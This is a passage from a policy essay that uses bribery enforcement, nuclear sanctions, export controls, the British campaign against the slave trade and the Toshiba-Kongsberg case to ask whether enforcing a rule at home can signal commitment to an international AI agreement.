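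The pause lasted 118 days. Under new guidelines issued in June, prosecutors are to focus on bribery that involves cartels, harms identifiable American companies, threatens national security or shows clear corrupt intent by individuals. Only senior officials may now authorize a new case, according to Daily Journal's *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act enforcement faces major shift*. The department dropped about half of its open investigations. The law firm Paul, Weiss counted at least four agreements with companies that the department ended early.

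Enforcement fell sharply. Just Security's *A Year Later*, by a former US anti-corruption coordinator, counts only three corporate cases resolved in 2025, two of which began with reports the companies made in earlier years. The SEC brought no FCPA cases in 2025 or the first half of 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026) describes the pace in the second quarter as slow and reports that the SEC was still closing older investigations without action.

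The Justice Department still enforces the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. It won a trial in February 2026, and A&O Shearman's *FCPA Settlement Tied to Cartel Bribes at US-Mexico Border* reports that the department also settled with a company whose bribes at the Mexican border had partly gone to a drug cartel. The settlement closely fits the new priorities.

This reversal is a rough test of why other governments enforced. If they had been reciprocating American restraint, they should have relaxed enforcement once the US government said it was worried about its own companies' competitiveness. If they had been free riding, they should have enforced more once the United States enforced less. If their enforcement depended mainly on their own companies' exposure to corruption, as Acorn and Allen's results suggest, little should have changed.

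The first reactions look more like the end of free riding. Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint anti-corruption taskforce of prosecutors. Just Security notes that such a group would normally have included the United States and that this one was meant to make up for its absence. Mondaq's *One Door Closes, Another Opens* discusses the American retreat alongside the European Union's anti-corruption directive. But the European Commission proposed that directive in 2023, so the pause can't have prompted it.

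The taskforce is weak evidence because three governments can easily announce one, while prosecutors need years to build a case. Siemens settled two years after the police raid, which was fast, so most cases that European prosecutors finished by late 2026 began before the pause. A steady number of completed cases would therefore be weak evidence of how governments reacted to the pause.

The pause also didn't remove the American threat to foreign companies. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring an FCPA charge, so a later administration could prosecute bribes paid today. Under the new guidelines, a French company that uses a bribe to beat an American competitor faces at least as much risk as before. The order loosened constraints on American companies much more than it reduced foreign companies' exposure. So European governments that kept enforcing may still have wanted to protect their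 companies from American prosecutors.

The reversal is easier to interpret as a signal from the United States. In 2020, an outsider could have cited a long record of cases under presidents of both parties as evidence of lasting commitment. A single order interrupted that record within weeks of a president's return to office. The order did not change the act, which leaves prosecutors free to decide which cases to bring. A statute requiring a regulator to act on certain AI violations would be harder to suspend.

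### Sanctions against nuclear weapons programs

Enforcement in the bribery studies mostly means fining companies. Sanctions on states that seek nuclear weapons pressure governments directly, and they provide the best statistical evidence that a believable threat can deter.

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that governments that fear sanctions don't start nuclear weapons programs, so success rates against existing programs miss most of the effect of sanctions. In his later book *Stopping the Bomb*, he found that American sanctions against existing programs had succeeded in three of 22 cases, or 14%.

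A study that counts only the sanctions imposed can understate how well a sanctions policy works, because it leaves out the governments that the threat deterred. Suppose 27 governments want nuclear weapons, but 20 of them depend so heavily on American trade, aid or protection that losing it would outweigh the benefit. If those 20 believe the threat of sanctions, they never start. The other seven go ahead, the United States sanctions all of them, and one gives up because the sanctions hurt more than it expected. The study would find a success rate of one in seven, or 14%, even though the policy prevented or ended 21 of the 27 programs, or 78%.

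Miller tested this idea with global data from 1950 to 2000. He argues that the threat became credible in the late 1970s, after Congress tied the president's hands with laws requiring sanctions on states that took certain steps toward nuclear weapons, and the government began to impose those sanctions regularly. From then on, states that depended heavily on the United States were less likely to start a weapons program, and the governments that did start one were mostly isolated and had little to lose.

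The exceptions also suggest that imposed sanctions work mainly when the target has misjudged how likely or how harsh they would be. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programs under American pressure, but they had started before the laws passed, when they had less reason to expect sanctions. Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down after many countries joined the sanctions, making them harsher than either had probably expected.

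It also matters that South Korea and Taiwan were American partners. Threatening a partner puts military cooperation and trade at risk, so a government that only wanted to keep the bomb from its enemies would have been less willing to make such threats. The AI equivalent is enforcing a training limit against an ally's leading developer as firmly as against a rival's.

Four scholars reviewed Miller's book in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*. They largely accepted that the threat of sanctions had helped but doubted that the statistics could isolate its effect. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had entered into force in 1970, and in the mid-1970s the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to restrict sales. Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that comparing the years before and after 1976 could pick up the treaty's effect as well as that of the American laws.

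Miller's results hold when he accounts for whether each country had joined the treaty. A treaty that discouraged every state equally also wouldn't explain why dependence on the United States mattered so much after 1976. But the treaty could have influenced America's close partners more than other states, in which case some of the effect Miller attributes to sanctions would have come from the treaty.

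Andrew Coe thought Miller had neglected the Soviet Union. Coe argued that if the United States had let its allies acquire nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have done the same, and both superpowers would have lost influence over their allies. They therefore worked together to stop any other country from acquiring the weapons. If Coe is right, one government's willingness to impose sanctions only partly explains why nuclear weapons spread so slowly. For AI, this would make joint enforcement by the United States and China much more valuable than enforcement by either alone.

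Julia Macdonald raised the doubt that matters most for signaling, which is that Miller has rich archival evidence on American decisions but less on what foreign governments believed. He often infers from a government's compliance that it found the threat credible, but compliance alone can't show what a government believes. Taiwan, for instance, might have believed the threat and continued its program anyway, because it feared that the United States would abandon Taiwan in any case or thought that it could keep the program secret.

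For sanctions to work, the target must also believe that it can avoid punishment by complying, a condition Miller discussed in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security. Heavy sanctions on Iraq continued after it had dismantled its weapons programs. Libya gave up its program in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow its leader. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions even though Iran had been complying.

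A government can have a strong reputation for resolve and still be unable to persuade anyone to comply. If China expected American controls on AI chips to continue no matter what limits it accepted, those controls would give it no reason to accept any. The United States would have to show that it lifts restrictions when the other side keeps its word, which it can't do through enforcement.

### Banks as enforcers, and sanctions as signals

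Private companies sometimes do most of the punishing of countries that fall short of international standards. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. In 2010 it began regularly publishing a list of countries that did not meet them. Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that international banks moved business away from listed countries, and that listing led governments to adopt stricter laws against terrorist financing.

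The list worked by changing beliefs, mainly bankers' beliefs about risk in the listed countries. A finance minister whose country was losing foreign loans had a reason to change the law even without a view of the task force's resolve. The task force could also be convincing without making a sacrifice, as long as it judged other countries' laws reliably enough that banks would act on what it published.

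An AI agreement could use a similar list if the companies that supply chips, cloud computing or insurance had reason to avoid countries that let developers break the rules. Such a list would work best against countries that need foreign suppliers. It would have little effect on the United States, and less and less effect on China as it builds its own chips.

*International Signaling and Economic Sanctions* (Whang and Kim, 2015) examined whether sanctions also work as signals by fitting a signaling game to historical disputes. In this approach, called structural estimation, researchers assume that governments play a particular game and look for the payoffs that would make the recorded decisions most likely. They can then calculate how much sanctions should have changed the target's opinion of the government imposing them.

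Targets learned very little about the sender's resolve from sanctions, and they changed their estimate of it much less often than they did after a military challenge. Imposing sanctions costs the sender so little that bluffers do it too, so the target can't tell them apart from governments that are determined to get their way. In terms of the shutdown example, the cost of sanctions is below the separating range.

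This estimate depends on the assumption that both sides reason as the model says, because Whang and Kim inferred target governments' beliefs from their behavior rather than observing them. The laboratory experiments give some reason to doubt this assumption, since receivers in Quek's game ignored a costly signal that should have convinced them. Selection could also affect the estimate. If a threat convinces some targets to give in before sanctions begin, the targets that face sanctions will be those that are hardest to impress.

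Whang and Kim's result is also compatible with Miller's. The threat Miller studied deterred governments because sanctions would hurt them and because Congress had made it awkward for a president to withhold them. Neither reason requires sanctions to hurt the United States much. A penalty that does little harm to the country imposing it can deter very well once a law makes it nearly automatic, but imposing it reveals little about what else that country's government would be willing to do.

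The same probably applies to a ban on selling AI chips to a company that breaks an agreement. The government that ordered the ban loses little, though a chipmaker loses some sales. Other companies may still obey the rule because they expect to lose their own chip supply if they break it.

### Changed beliefs or changed incentives?

The design of the bribery studies makes them especially poor at detecting a signal of American commitment. Kaczmarek and Newman compared countries whose companies had faced an American case with countries whose companies had not. But any government could read about the American case against Siemens, a German company. If it convinced officials in Norway and Japan as well as in Germany that the United States was serious about bribery, all three countries should have become more willing to enforce, and a comparison between them would miss this shared increase. The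 comparison can detect the additional effect on Germany of a case against its own company. Much of that effect must come from scandal, evidence and fear of losing control over the case.

For the same reason, Acorn and Allen's weaker result is little evidence against signaling. They too compared countries that had all seen the same signal. A general rise in enforcement after 1999 would be consistent with signaling, but the new convention, the OECD reviews or growing trade could explain it just as well.

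The French case is more direct evidence that behavior can change without trust. In a 2019 report, Gauvain accused the United States of economic warfare. A year later, French authorities joined the settlement with Airbus, the European aircraft manufacturer, and France collected about $1.8 billion of the penalties while the United States collected about $295 million. French prosecutors had strong reasons to take part, regardless of what French officials thought of American motives.

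Miller's study comes closest to showing that beliefs changed governments' behavior. Sanctions would have hurt dependent states before the 1970s too, but those states had less reason to expect them. The belief was about American resolve, and the states that held it feared punishment themselves. None of these studies measures whether a government that enforces a rule against its own companies persuades other governments to restrain theirs, which is the most important question for an AI agreement between rivals.

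The bribery records could help answer that question. The largest FCPA settlement was with an American bank, Goldman Sachs, in 2020. Researchers could examine how often prosecutors opened new cases before and after it in countries that received no share of the penalty and had no company under American investigation. Governments in those countries had no fine to collect and no company to protect. If they became more active after large American cases against American companies, but not after equally large cases against foreign companies, the best explanation would be that they had learned something about the United States' willingness to restrain its own companies.

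## How companies respond to enforcement

When a government enforces an AI rule, companies usually bear most of the cost, so foreign observers have to look at what happened to the companies to judge how much the government sacrificed. Companies also know things that outsiders don't, such as how often inspectors visit and whether a competitor got a quiet exemption. Because companies lobby, an enforcement case that hurts one can change how strongly its government supports an agreement.

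Companies' actions are often better evidence than their statements. A developer that wants relief from a rule has a reason to exaggerate its cost, and may play it down when talking to investors. If the developer hires a large compliance staff or cancels a product, it is giving up its own money because it expects enforcement to continue. An official in Beijing who can't tell how much Washington sacrificed in a shutdown can at least follow the developer's share price and hiring.

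### When does it pay to comply?

A violation is profitable if the gain is larger than the expected fine. Suppose skipping a required safety test would gain a company $20 million, and the fine is $50 million. A 10% chance of a fine (an expected $5 million) won't deter the company, but a 50% chance (an expected $25 million) should, since the break-even point is 40%. The government could also leave the chance at 10% and raise the fine above $200 million.

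In *Foreign Bribery*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied all 143 American enforcement actions for foreign bribery against listed companies between 1978 and May 2013. They estimated that a bribing company had a 6.4% chance of being caught each year. At that rate, penalties would have had to be about 8.3 times as large to make the average bribe unprofitable. With the same penalties, the chance of being caught would have had to rise to 52.8%. These figures depend on a model of how common bribery is, because nobody can count undiscovered bribes.

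Investors and customers added little to the government's punishment for bribery. Companies that faced only bribery charges lost 2.6% of their share value on average, compared with 33.1% for companies that also faced charges of financial fraud. Most of the difference came from damage to reputation. Fraud harms the people a company does business with, while bribery mainly harms outsiders. A developer that secretly exceeded a limit on AI training would also mainly harm outsiders, and its customers might get a better product. Regulators therefore shouldn't expect investors and customers to punish such a violation.

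Doubling the chance of a fine raises the expected fine as much as doubling its size, but research on actual offenders often finds that the chance matters more. Nagin concludes in *Deterrence*, from studies of ordinary crime, that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, studied wastewater from 508 large American chemical plants between 1995 and 2001. Where enforcement was already strong, raising either the likelihood or the size of penalties reduced pollution, and likelihood had the larger effect. Where enforcement was weak, raising either one increased pollution. They suggest that some managers comply because they think they should, and that a minor threat weakens this motive without being enough to deter violations.

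*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) comes closest to showing that enforcement works as a signal. It followed 217 American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. One additional fine reduced violations statewide by about two-thirds in the following year, and other mills responded almost as strongly as the mill that was fined. Fining one mill doesn't change the law for the others, so they probably responded because they now believed the regulator was more determined to enforce it. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect.

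*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 58 studies of corporate crime and found that punitive sanctions alone had no significant effect on companies. Regulatory policies such as regular inspections had some effect, and combinations of measures worked most consistently.

The paper mills may have been unusual because they had to report their discharges every month. Regulators already knew about many violations but seldom punished them, so even one fine gave the mills new information about the risk of punishment. By contrast, a larger fine does little to deter hidden AI training if the regulator can't find the training run. The regulator's willingness to impose fines matters more when the violation is public, such as a developer's failure to publish a required safety plan.

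### Compliance with another country's law

American bribery cases against foreign companies show how companies react to the threat of enforcement by another country's government. The United States brought four such cases before 2005 and 97 from then until 2017. *Policeman for the World* (Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, 2020) used this increase to study how companies changed their behavior.

They first compared investment in more and less corrupt countries before and after the increase in American enforcement, using investors from countries outside the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention as a comparison group. Direct investment in the more corrupt countries fell by about 2.9% among convention members other than the United States. It fell by almost the same amount, 3.0%, among members that had never actively enforced their own bribery laws, which suggests that their companies were reacting to American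 prosecutors. American companies didn't reduce their investment more than the others did.

Other events around 2005 could have affected whole countries, so Christensen and colleagues also compared foreign companies investing in the same place. Some had a stock listing or operations in the United States, which made them easier for American prosecutors to reach. These companies cut their capital spending in corrupt countries by about 16% more than companies without such ties.

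Companies also became more careful. When companies under American jurisdiction bought a business in a corrupt country, the time between signing and completing the deal grew by about 34%, or 43 days. Companies operating in corrupt countries also became 7.5 percentage points less likely to report weaknesses in their internal controls, although there was almost no earlier data for comparison.

The study doesn't measure bribery, and some of the lost investment may not have involved any. Even companies that never bribe anyone have to pay for controls to detect bribery. Walmart, for example, paid a $282 million fine in 2019, but it also spent $613 million on investigating its conduct and $294 million on a compliance program. The largest cuts in investment came from companies whose structure made good controls hard to maintain. An AI rule with heavy paperwork might likewise drive away developers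 that can't afford to prove they comply, along with those that intended to cheat.

Like the French prosecutors in the Airbus case, these companies could respond without trusting Washington's motives.

### Designing a product to fit the rule

A company can also follow the text of a rule while avoiding much of its effect. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, did this several times after the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. The original rule covered very fast chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Within weeks, Nvidia offered the A800, which computed as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second.

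| Chip | Offered to China | How it fit the rule | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Late 2022 | Slower connections to other chips | New rules covered it in October 2023 |
| H800 | 2023 | Slower connections to other chips | New rules covered it in October 2023 |
| H20 | 2024 | Much less computing power, but fast memory | Washington required a license in April 2025, then agreed that summer to grant licenses |
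| H200 | 2026 | No redesign, because Washington relaxed the rule | Nvidia stopped shipments by November 2026 |

The H800's slower connections hindered the training of large models but did not prevent it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800 chips. After the 2023 rules limited computing power more directly, Nvidia designed the H20, which was poorly suited to training large models but good at running them.

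A successful redesign makes enforcement a weaker signal as well as a weaker constraint. If a company recovers most of its sales within weeks, its government has given up little. Whether the government then closes the gap in the rules is more informative, because by then it knows that the gap exists and that a domestic company profits from it. Washington closed the first gap after about a year, at Nvidia's expense, which was further evidence of its resolve.

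A numerical limit on AI training would encourage developers to stay just under it and use their remaining computing power for whatever the limit didn't count. Regulators therefore need to be able to revise the limit quickly. But that would also let them loosen it quickly, and companies will lobby them to do so.

### Losing customers and avoiding jurisdictions

If no product complies with the rule, the company loses the customer. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) estimated what this cost American suppliers. They searched supply-chain data for American suppliers to 732 Chinese companies, universities and other institutions on the Commerce Department's export control lists, then compared these suppliers with similar companies in the same industry.

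When the department listed a supplier's customer, the supplier's share price fell by about 2.5% more than expected. The average affected supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost $130 billion. Their revenue, profits and employment also declined. Over the next three years, they didn't replace the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries.

Suppliers went further than the law required. They also became more likely to end relationships with unlisted Chinese customers and less likely to start new ones. Crosignani and colleagues attribute this to suppliers' fear that they could be held liable if unlisted customers passed goods on to listed ones. This caution can make a control much broader in practice than in law, and Chinese officials may assume Washington intended the broader effect.

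Whang and Kim concluded that sanctions cost the sender too little to reveal much about its resolve. Export controls on China seem to be better evidence, especially when Washington keeps expanding the lists after seeing what earlier additions cost. But the government bore only part of the $130 billion loss, and accepting that loss shows resolve against China rather than restraint.

Foreign competitors gained some of the business that American suppliers lost. Listed Chinese companies found new suppliers in China and bought more from existing foreign suppliers that the controls didn't cover. For example, they bought more chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML until the Dutch government restricted those exports several years later under American pressure.

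Other companies try to stay out of a regulator's reach. The New York City Bar Association reported that foreign companies not subject to the FCPA were wary of listing shares in the United States, or of buying an American company with their own stock, because either step would bring them under the law. Still, *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements* reports that the number of foreign companies listed there has grown dramatically over the last two decades. Enforcement also became much heavier in those years, so access to American investors was apparently worth the risk for many companies. A small country has less to offer, so an AI developer that expects heavy fines there may stop selling in that market.

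### Fighting the rule or extending it to rivals

Enforcing a rule against domestic companies may turn them against any international agreement based on it. A company that has just lost money because of a rule has a reason to spend more money getting rid of it, and it can complain that its foreign rivals don't have to follow the rule. But it can also use that complaint to argue that the rule should bind those rivals too.

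American companies asked both for a weaker foreign bribery law and for similar rules to bind their foreign competitors. *Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster, 2017) describes their argument that the law, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, put them at a competitive disadvantage. Many of them tried to weaken it in the 1980s. In 1988 Congress narrowed parts of the law but also asked the president to negotiate an agreement that would bind other countries. Companies still had to obey the law, so they had a reason to want the negotiations to succeed. Fritz Heimann, a lawyer at General Electric, helped found Transparency International, which campaigned for the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention.

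The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers have been less supportive of anti-bribery rules than some other businesses, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016).

The history also supports the equal-rules argument less than it first appears to. American authorities rarely enforced the law before the convention, so companies were mostly reacting to a statute and a small risk of prosecution. Light enforcement may partly explain why they didn't fight harder for repeal. It is uncertain whether they would have supported a convention if prosecutors had brought twenty cases a year in the 1980s.

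Business failed to stop enforcement from increasing after the main competitors had joined the convention. *The Political Economy of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* argues that many American companies may benefit from enforcement, and cites congressional testimony, business surveys and interviews with compliance officers. One possible benefit is that a company can refuse an official's demand for a bribe more convincingly if the official knows that the company's competitors would also face prosecution for paying.

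Nvidia mainly sought relief for itself. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200 to China, and in January 2026 the United States began to consider licenses case by case. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that Huang was still arguing in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

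According to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but its interim chief executive said in November that shipments had stopped, without giving a reason. Beijing had been restricting imports, and around 600,000 H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting its approval. On the day of her statement, Nvidia also announced a board committee to oversee export controls, which suggests that it expects them to remain a problem.

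A company deciding whether to lobby for a rule's repeal or for an international agreement that binds its rivals should compare the expected savings. Suppose the rule costs it 10 a year, 4 in compliance and 6 in business lost to foreign rivals that the rule doesn't cover. Repeal would save the company 10, and an agreement that bound those rivals would save it 6. If lobbying for either costs the same and the agreement has a 50% chance of success, the company should seek repeal only if the chance of repeal is above 30%.

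Companies are more likely to support an agreement when the domestic rule is hard to remove. Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act after a national scandal, and repealing it would have required another vote. Officials could relax chip licensing without a vote, so Nvidia had a better chance of getting what it wanted from the administration. A statute is only partial protection, because a president can pause enforcement without repealing the law, as President Trump did with the bribery law in 2025.

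A company is also more likely to support an agreement when most of its losses come from rivals that don't face the same rules and the agreement could realistically cover them. In the 1990s, many of the American exporters' main competitors were based in countries that joined the convention. Christensen and colleagues found that where investors from non-member countries were already well established, those investors increased their investment by up to 43% of the amount that investors from member countries withdrew. An agreement that excluded China, or that China could secretly ignore, would therefore bring little relief to an American AI developer whose closest rival is Chinese.

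A company may even benefit from enforcement if it can comply more cheaply than its rivals, as the chemical company DuPont hoped to do with substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. A chip exporter has less to gain, because the rule forbids the sales it wants to make. Applying the rule to its foreign competitors would keep them from taking its customers, but the exporter still couldn't sell to those customers.

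The government also influences which strategy a company chooses. If it fines a leading developer while negotiating to bind foreign developers to the same rule, the fined developer has a reason to help the negotiators. The developer's best hope of relief is to weaken the rule at home if the government shows no interest in an agreement.

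## Historical cases: the slave trade, submarine technology, the ozone layer and bank secrecy

In four well-known cases, one government enforced a rule before most others were willing to, and wider rules followed. Unlike the bribery statistics, these cases include a record of what officials elsewhere said when they changed course. Those statements may not give the real reason, because a minister who has given in to a threat would rather say that he was persuaded.

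### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Britain had more to lose from ending the slave trade than any other country. Its ships carried 52% of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 anyway. In 1833 it voted to free the slaves in British colonies and to pay their owners £20 million.

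The British expected other countries to follow quickly. Several agreed in principle, but slave traders switched to the flags of countries that did not let Britain search their ships. From 1811 to 1850 they still carried about 525,000 people across the Atlantic each decade. Britain's share of world sugar production fell to 15% by 1850 while its competitors expanded, which is close to what one would expect from Hoel's argument about acting first.

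*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Britain also lost about 5,000 lives, most of them to disease. Enforcement through patrols, courts and diplomacy cost 0.05% of national income, less than a thirtieth of what Britain gave up by restraining itself. The largest losses were the slave trade itself, including the goods Britain had supplied to slave traders (0.55%), and exports to the British West Indies (0.54%). The published items add up to 1.95%, not 1.78%, perhaps because some of them overlap, but the proportions are clear.

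Britain's losses on sugar should in theory have been a very strong signal, since a government that only pretended to oppose the slave trade would not have accepted them for decades. Yet French and American observers suspected that the patrols were a cover for British control of the seas. In 1845 French anger forced Britain to suspend an agreement that had let each navy search the other country's merchant ships. The losses were good evidence that Britain opposed the slave trade, but the French were worried about what else the British navy would do with a right to stop their ships, and the losses were no evidence about that.

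Britain persisted in its campaign against the slave trade mainly because of domestic politics, according to Kaufmann and Pape. Protestants outside the Church of England, who formed the core of the antislavery movement, made up about 21% of voters after the electoral reform of 1832. The gap between the two main parties was usually much smaller than that, so a government that abandoned the campaign risked losing office. Yoder found that voters seldom punish leaders for breaking promises of restraint, but British voters might well have done so, because they saw ending slavery as removing a stain on their own country rather than as a favor owed to foreigners.

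The British navy's patrols had at best modest success in reducing the slave trade. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarizes research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that the patrols took up more than 14% of the fleet at their peak around 1850. The navy captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) cites an estimate that the navy stopped about 10% of the traffic, and a customs officers' rule that nobody can suppress an illegal trade with profits above 30%. The estimate and the rule are roughly consistent, since a trader who earns 30% on a successful voyage and loses everything if the navy captures the ship breaks even when the chance of capture is 23%, more than twice the estimated rate.

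Britain therefore put more pressure on governments. An act of 1839 authorized the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships without Portugal's consent, and Portugal accepted a satisfactory treaty three years later. In 1845 the Aberdeen Act did the same for Brazilian ships.

Brazil was by then the largest market. It had banned slave imports in 1831 under a treaty that Britain had demanded in return for recognizing its independence, but it hardly enforced the ban. Bethell, in *Britain and Brazil (1808–1914)*, reports that traders landed more than 750,000 people there between 1831 and 1850. The Aberdeen Act made little difference at first. Imports reached 60,000 in 1848, partly because in 1846 Britain had given up the duties that favored sugar from its own colonies, which raised demand for slave-grown sugar from Brazil and Cuba.

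In 1850 Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, sent warships into Brazilian waters and ports to seize slave ships, and in July they exchanged fire with a Brazilian fort. Brazil passed a new law against the slave trade on September 4 and this time enforced it. The number of enslaved people brought to Brazil fell to 3,278 in 1851 and fewer than 1,000 in 1852.

### Did Britain persuade Brazil or coerce it?

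Brazil's foreign minister, Paulino Soares de Sousa, told the deputies that the rest of the civilized world had turned against the slave trade, and asked, "can we resist the torrent?" He also warned that a conflict with Britain would paralyze commerce, cut public revenue and perhaps encourage slaves to revolt, at a time when Brazil was preparing for a possible war with Argentina.

The timing suggests that coercion, more than moral argument, ended the trade. The moral argument had been available since at least 1815, when the European powers declared the trade repugnant to humanity, and Brazilian governments had ignored it for most of that time. The new element in 1850 was British warships in Brazilian harbors. Palmerston evidently agreed, because in 1858, after imports had stopped, he wanted to keep the Aberdeen Act in reserve "in case the Brazilians should revert to their bad courses".

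But the threat would probably have failed ten years earlier. Bethell argues that the Brazilian government of the day was the first with the legitimacy and resources to overrule the slave owners. A temporary glut of slaves also made the law easier to accept. In the terms Chayes and Chayes used for treaty compliance, Brazil had lacked both the will and the capacity to enforce the ban, and pressure from warships could change only the first of these.

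Historians have proposed other causes. Needell (2001), in *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850*, reviewed claims that Brazilian slaveholders acted from fear of insurrection or yellow fever. He doubted them and concluded that British pressure was central, together with the quality of Brazil's leadership. *Slave resistance and the abolition of the trans-Atlantic slave trade to Brazil* describes a rival school of historians who treat slave resistance as a key cause. It cites a large revolt in Salvador in 1835, after which many people called for an end to the trade. Because the revolt came fifteen years before the effective law, it may better explain why some Brazilians opposed the trade than why the government acted in 1850.

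Brazil may also have overestimated British resolve. In 1850 the House of Commons defeated a motion to end the treaties and the African patrols by 232 votes to 154, and the margin would have been smaller if Palmerston and the prime minister had not threatened to resign. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* finds that Britain was partly bluffing after the July clash, which had alarmed its own naval officers. If Brazil had held out for another year, Parliament might have given up first.

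Britain treated stronger countries differently, backing down when the United States objected to its searches of ships in 1841 and again in 1858. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the slave trade, but that figure includes reductions achieved by coercing Brazil and Spanish Cuba. France ended its part in the trade after a revolution in 1848, for reasons that had little to do with Britain. If relations among the leading AI powers are more like those between Britain and France than those between Britain and Brazil, the relevant precedent is Britain's self-restraint, which did not lead countries of similar power to follow.

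### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the quiet submarines

In the early 1980s the Toshiba Machine Company of Japan sold the Soviet Union large machines for cutting ship propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. Smoother propellers make a submarine quieter and harder to track. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), the first four machines cost $17.4 million, and both companies got export approval by describing their goods as less advanced than they were.

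The sale broke the rules of CoCom, the committee through which 16 allies, including the United States, Japan and Norway, limited exports of militarily useful goods to communist countries. CoCom could not punish companies itself, so it depended on each member to act against its own companies.

*The Toshiba Case* (1990), by a CIA officer who worked on it, shows how slowly Japan acted. The United States raised the sales with Tokyo in the first half of 1986, and Japan denied them. In December, American officials returned with better intelligence, which Japan rejected, relying on information from Toshiba. The United States then presented evidence at a CoCom meeting in January 1987. Norway began a serious investigation within weeks, while Japan denied the sales again. Tokyo opened its own investigation only in April, after the story had reached the American press and Congress had taken an interest.

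A chronology in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) shows that Japan then moved fast. Police raided 14 Toshiba Machine offices and homes on April 30. On May 15 the government announced that it would bar the company from all trade with the Soviet bloc for a year, a penalty King's College London puts at more than $100 million. Police arrested two senior company officials later that month. By September Japan had raised the maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that it also promised to increase its export control staff from 40 to 80. A court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives in March 1988.

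Norway closed the Kongsberg subsidiary that had made the sale and charged its sales manager. It could not charge anyone else with export violations, because a two-year time limit ran out the day after investigators finished. The government then proposed a law extending the limit to ten years.

The American government's own penalties were mild at first. It declined to renew an export license for one Toshiba subsidiary and reviewed the companies' defense contracts more strictly. Congress wanted much harsher ones. Both houses voted for sanctions in the summer of 1987, and several members smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer in front of the press. The Reagan administration opposed the sanctions. In a statement on September 18, the White House welcomed the Japanese and Norwegian reforms and argued that the real problem was weak national control systems (Reagan Library, 1987). Congress still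 passed sanctions in August 1988, which shut Toshiba Machine and the Kongsberg subsidiary out of the American market for three years and barred the parent companies from most federal contracts.

Japan had changed its law almost a year earlier, so the threat of sanctions can explain the change, but the sanctions themselves can't. This matches Miller's finding that the threat of nuclear sanctions had more effect than the sanctions. The case also illustrates his warning about assurance, because Toshiba was punished after Japan had done most of what Washington asked. State Department officials argued that allies would have less reason to cooperate if they faced costly sanctions anyway.

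Fear for Japanese exports fits the timing of Japan's response better than a sense of betrayal or alarm at the Soviet threat. The government had been able to read about that threat for years, and it rejected the evidence while the issue was a private matter between officials. Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone later accused Toshiba Machine of "betraying Japan" through the sale and agreed to joint research on detecting submarines.

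Japan knew that American motives were mixed. The CIA officer wrote that some members of Congress used the case to stoke anger about the trade deficit. Such a motive weakens the case as a signal of commitment to the rule, but it can make a threat more believable. Japan could expect Congress to shut out Toshiba without believing that Congress cared about submarines.

Japan responded differently to a second accusation. In August 1987 American intelligence agencies found what they considered strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba's parent company had passed microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe. The Japanese government promised an investigation and then denied any wrongdoing. By then the White House was trying to calm Congress and did not want to pursue the accusation. Because the evidence was weaker and the American government was divided, Japan had little reason to give way again.

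The harm was also less certain than the speeches suggested. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. American officials contradicted one another about whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

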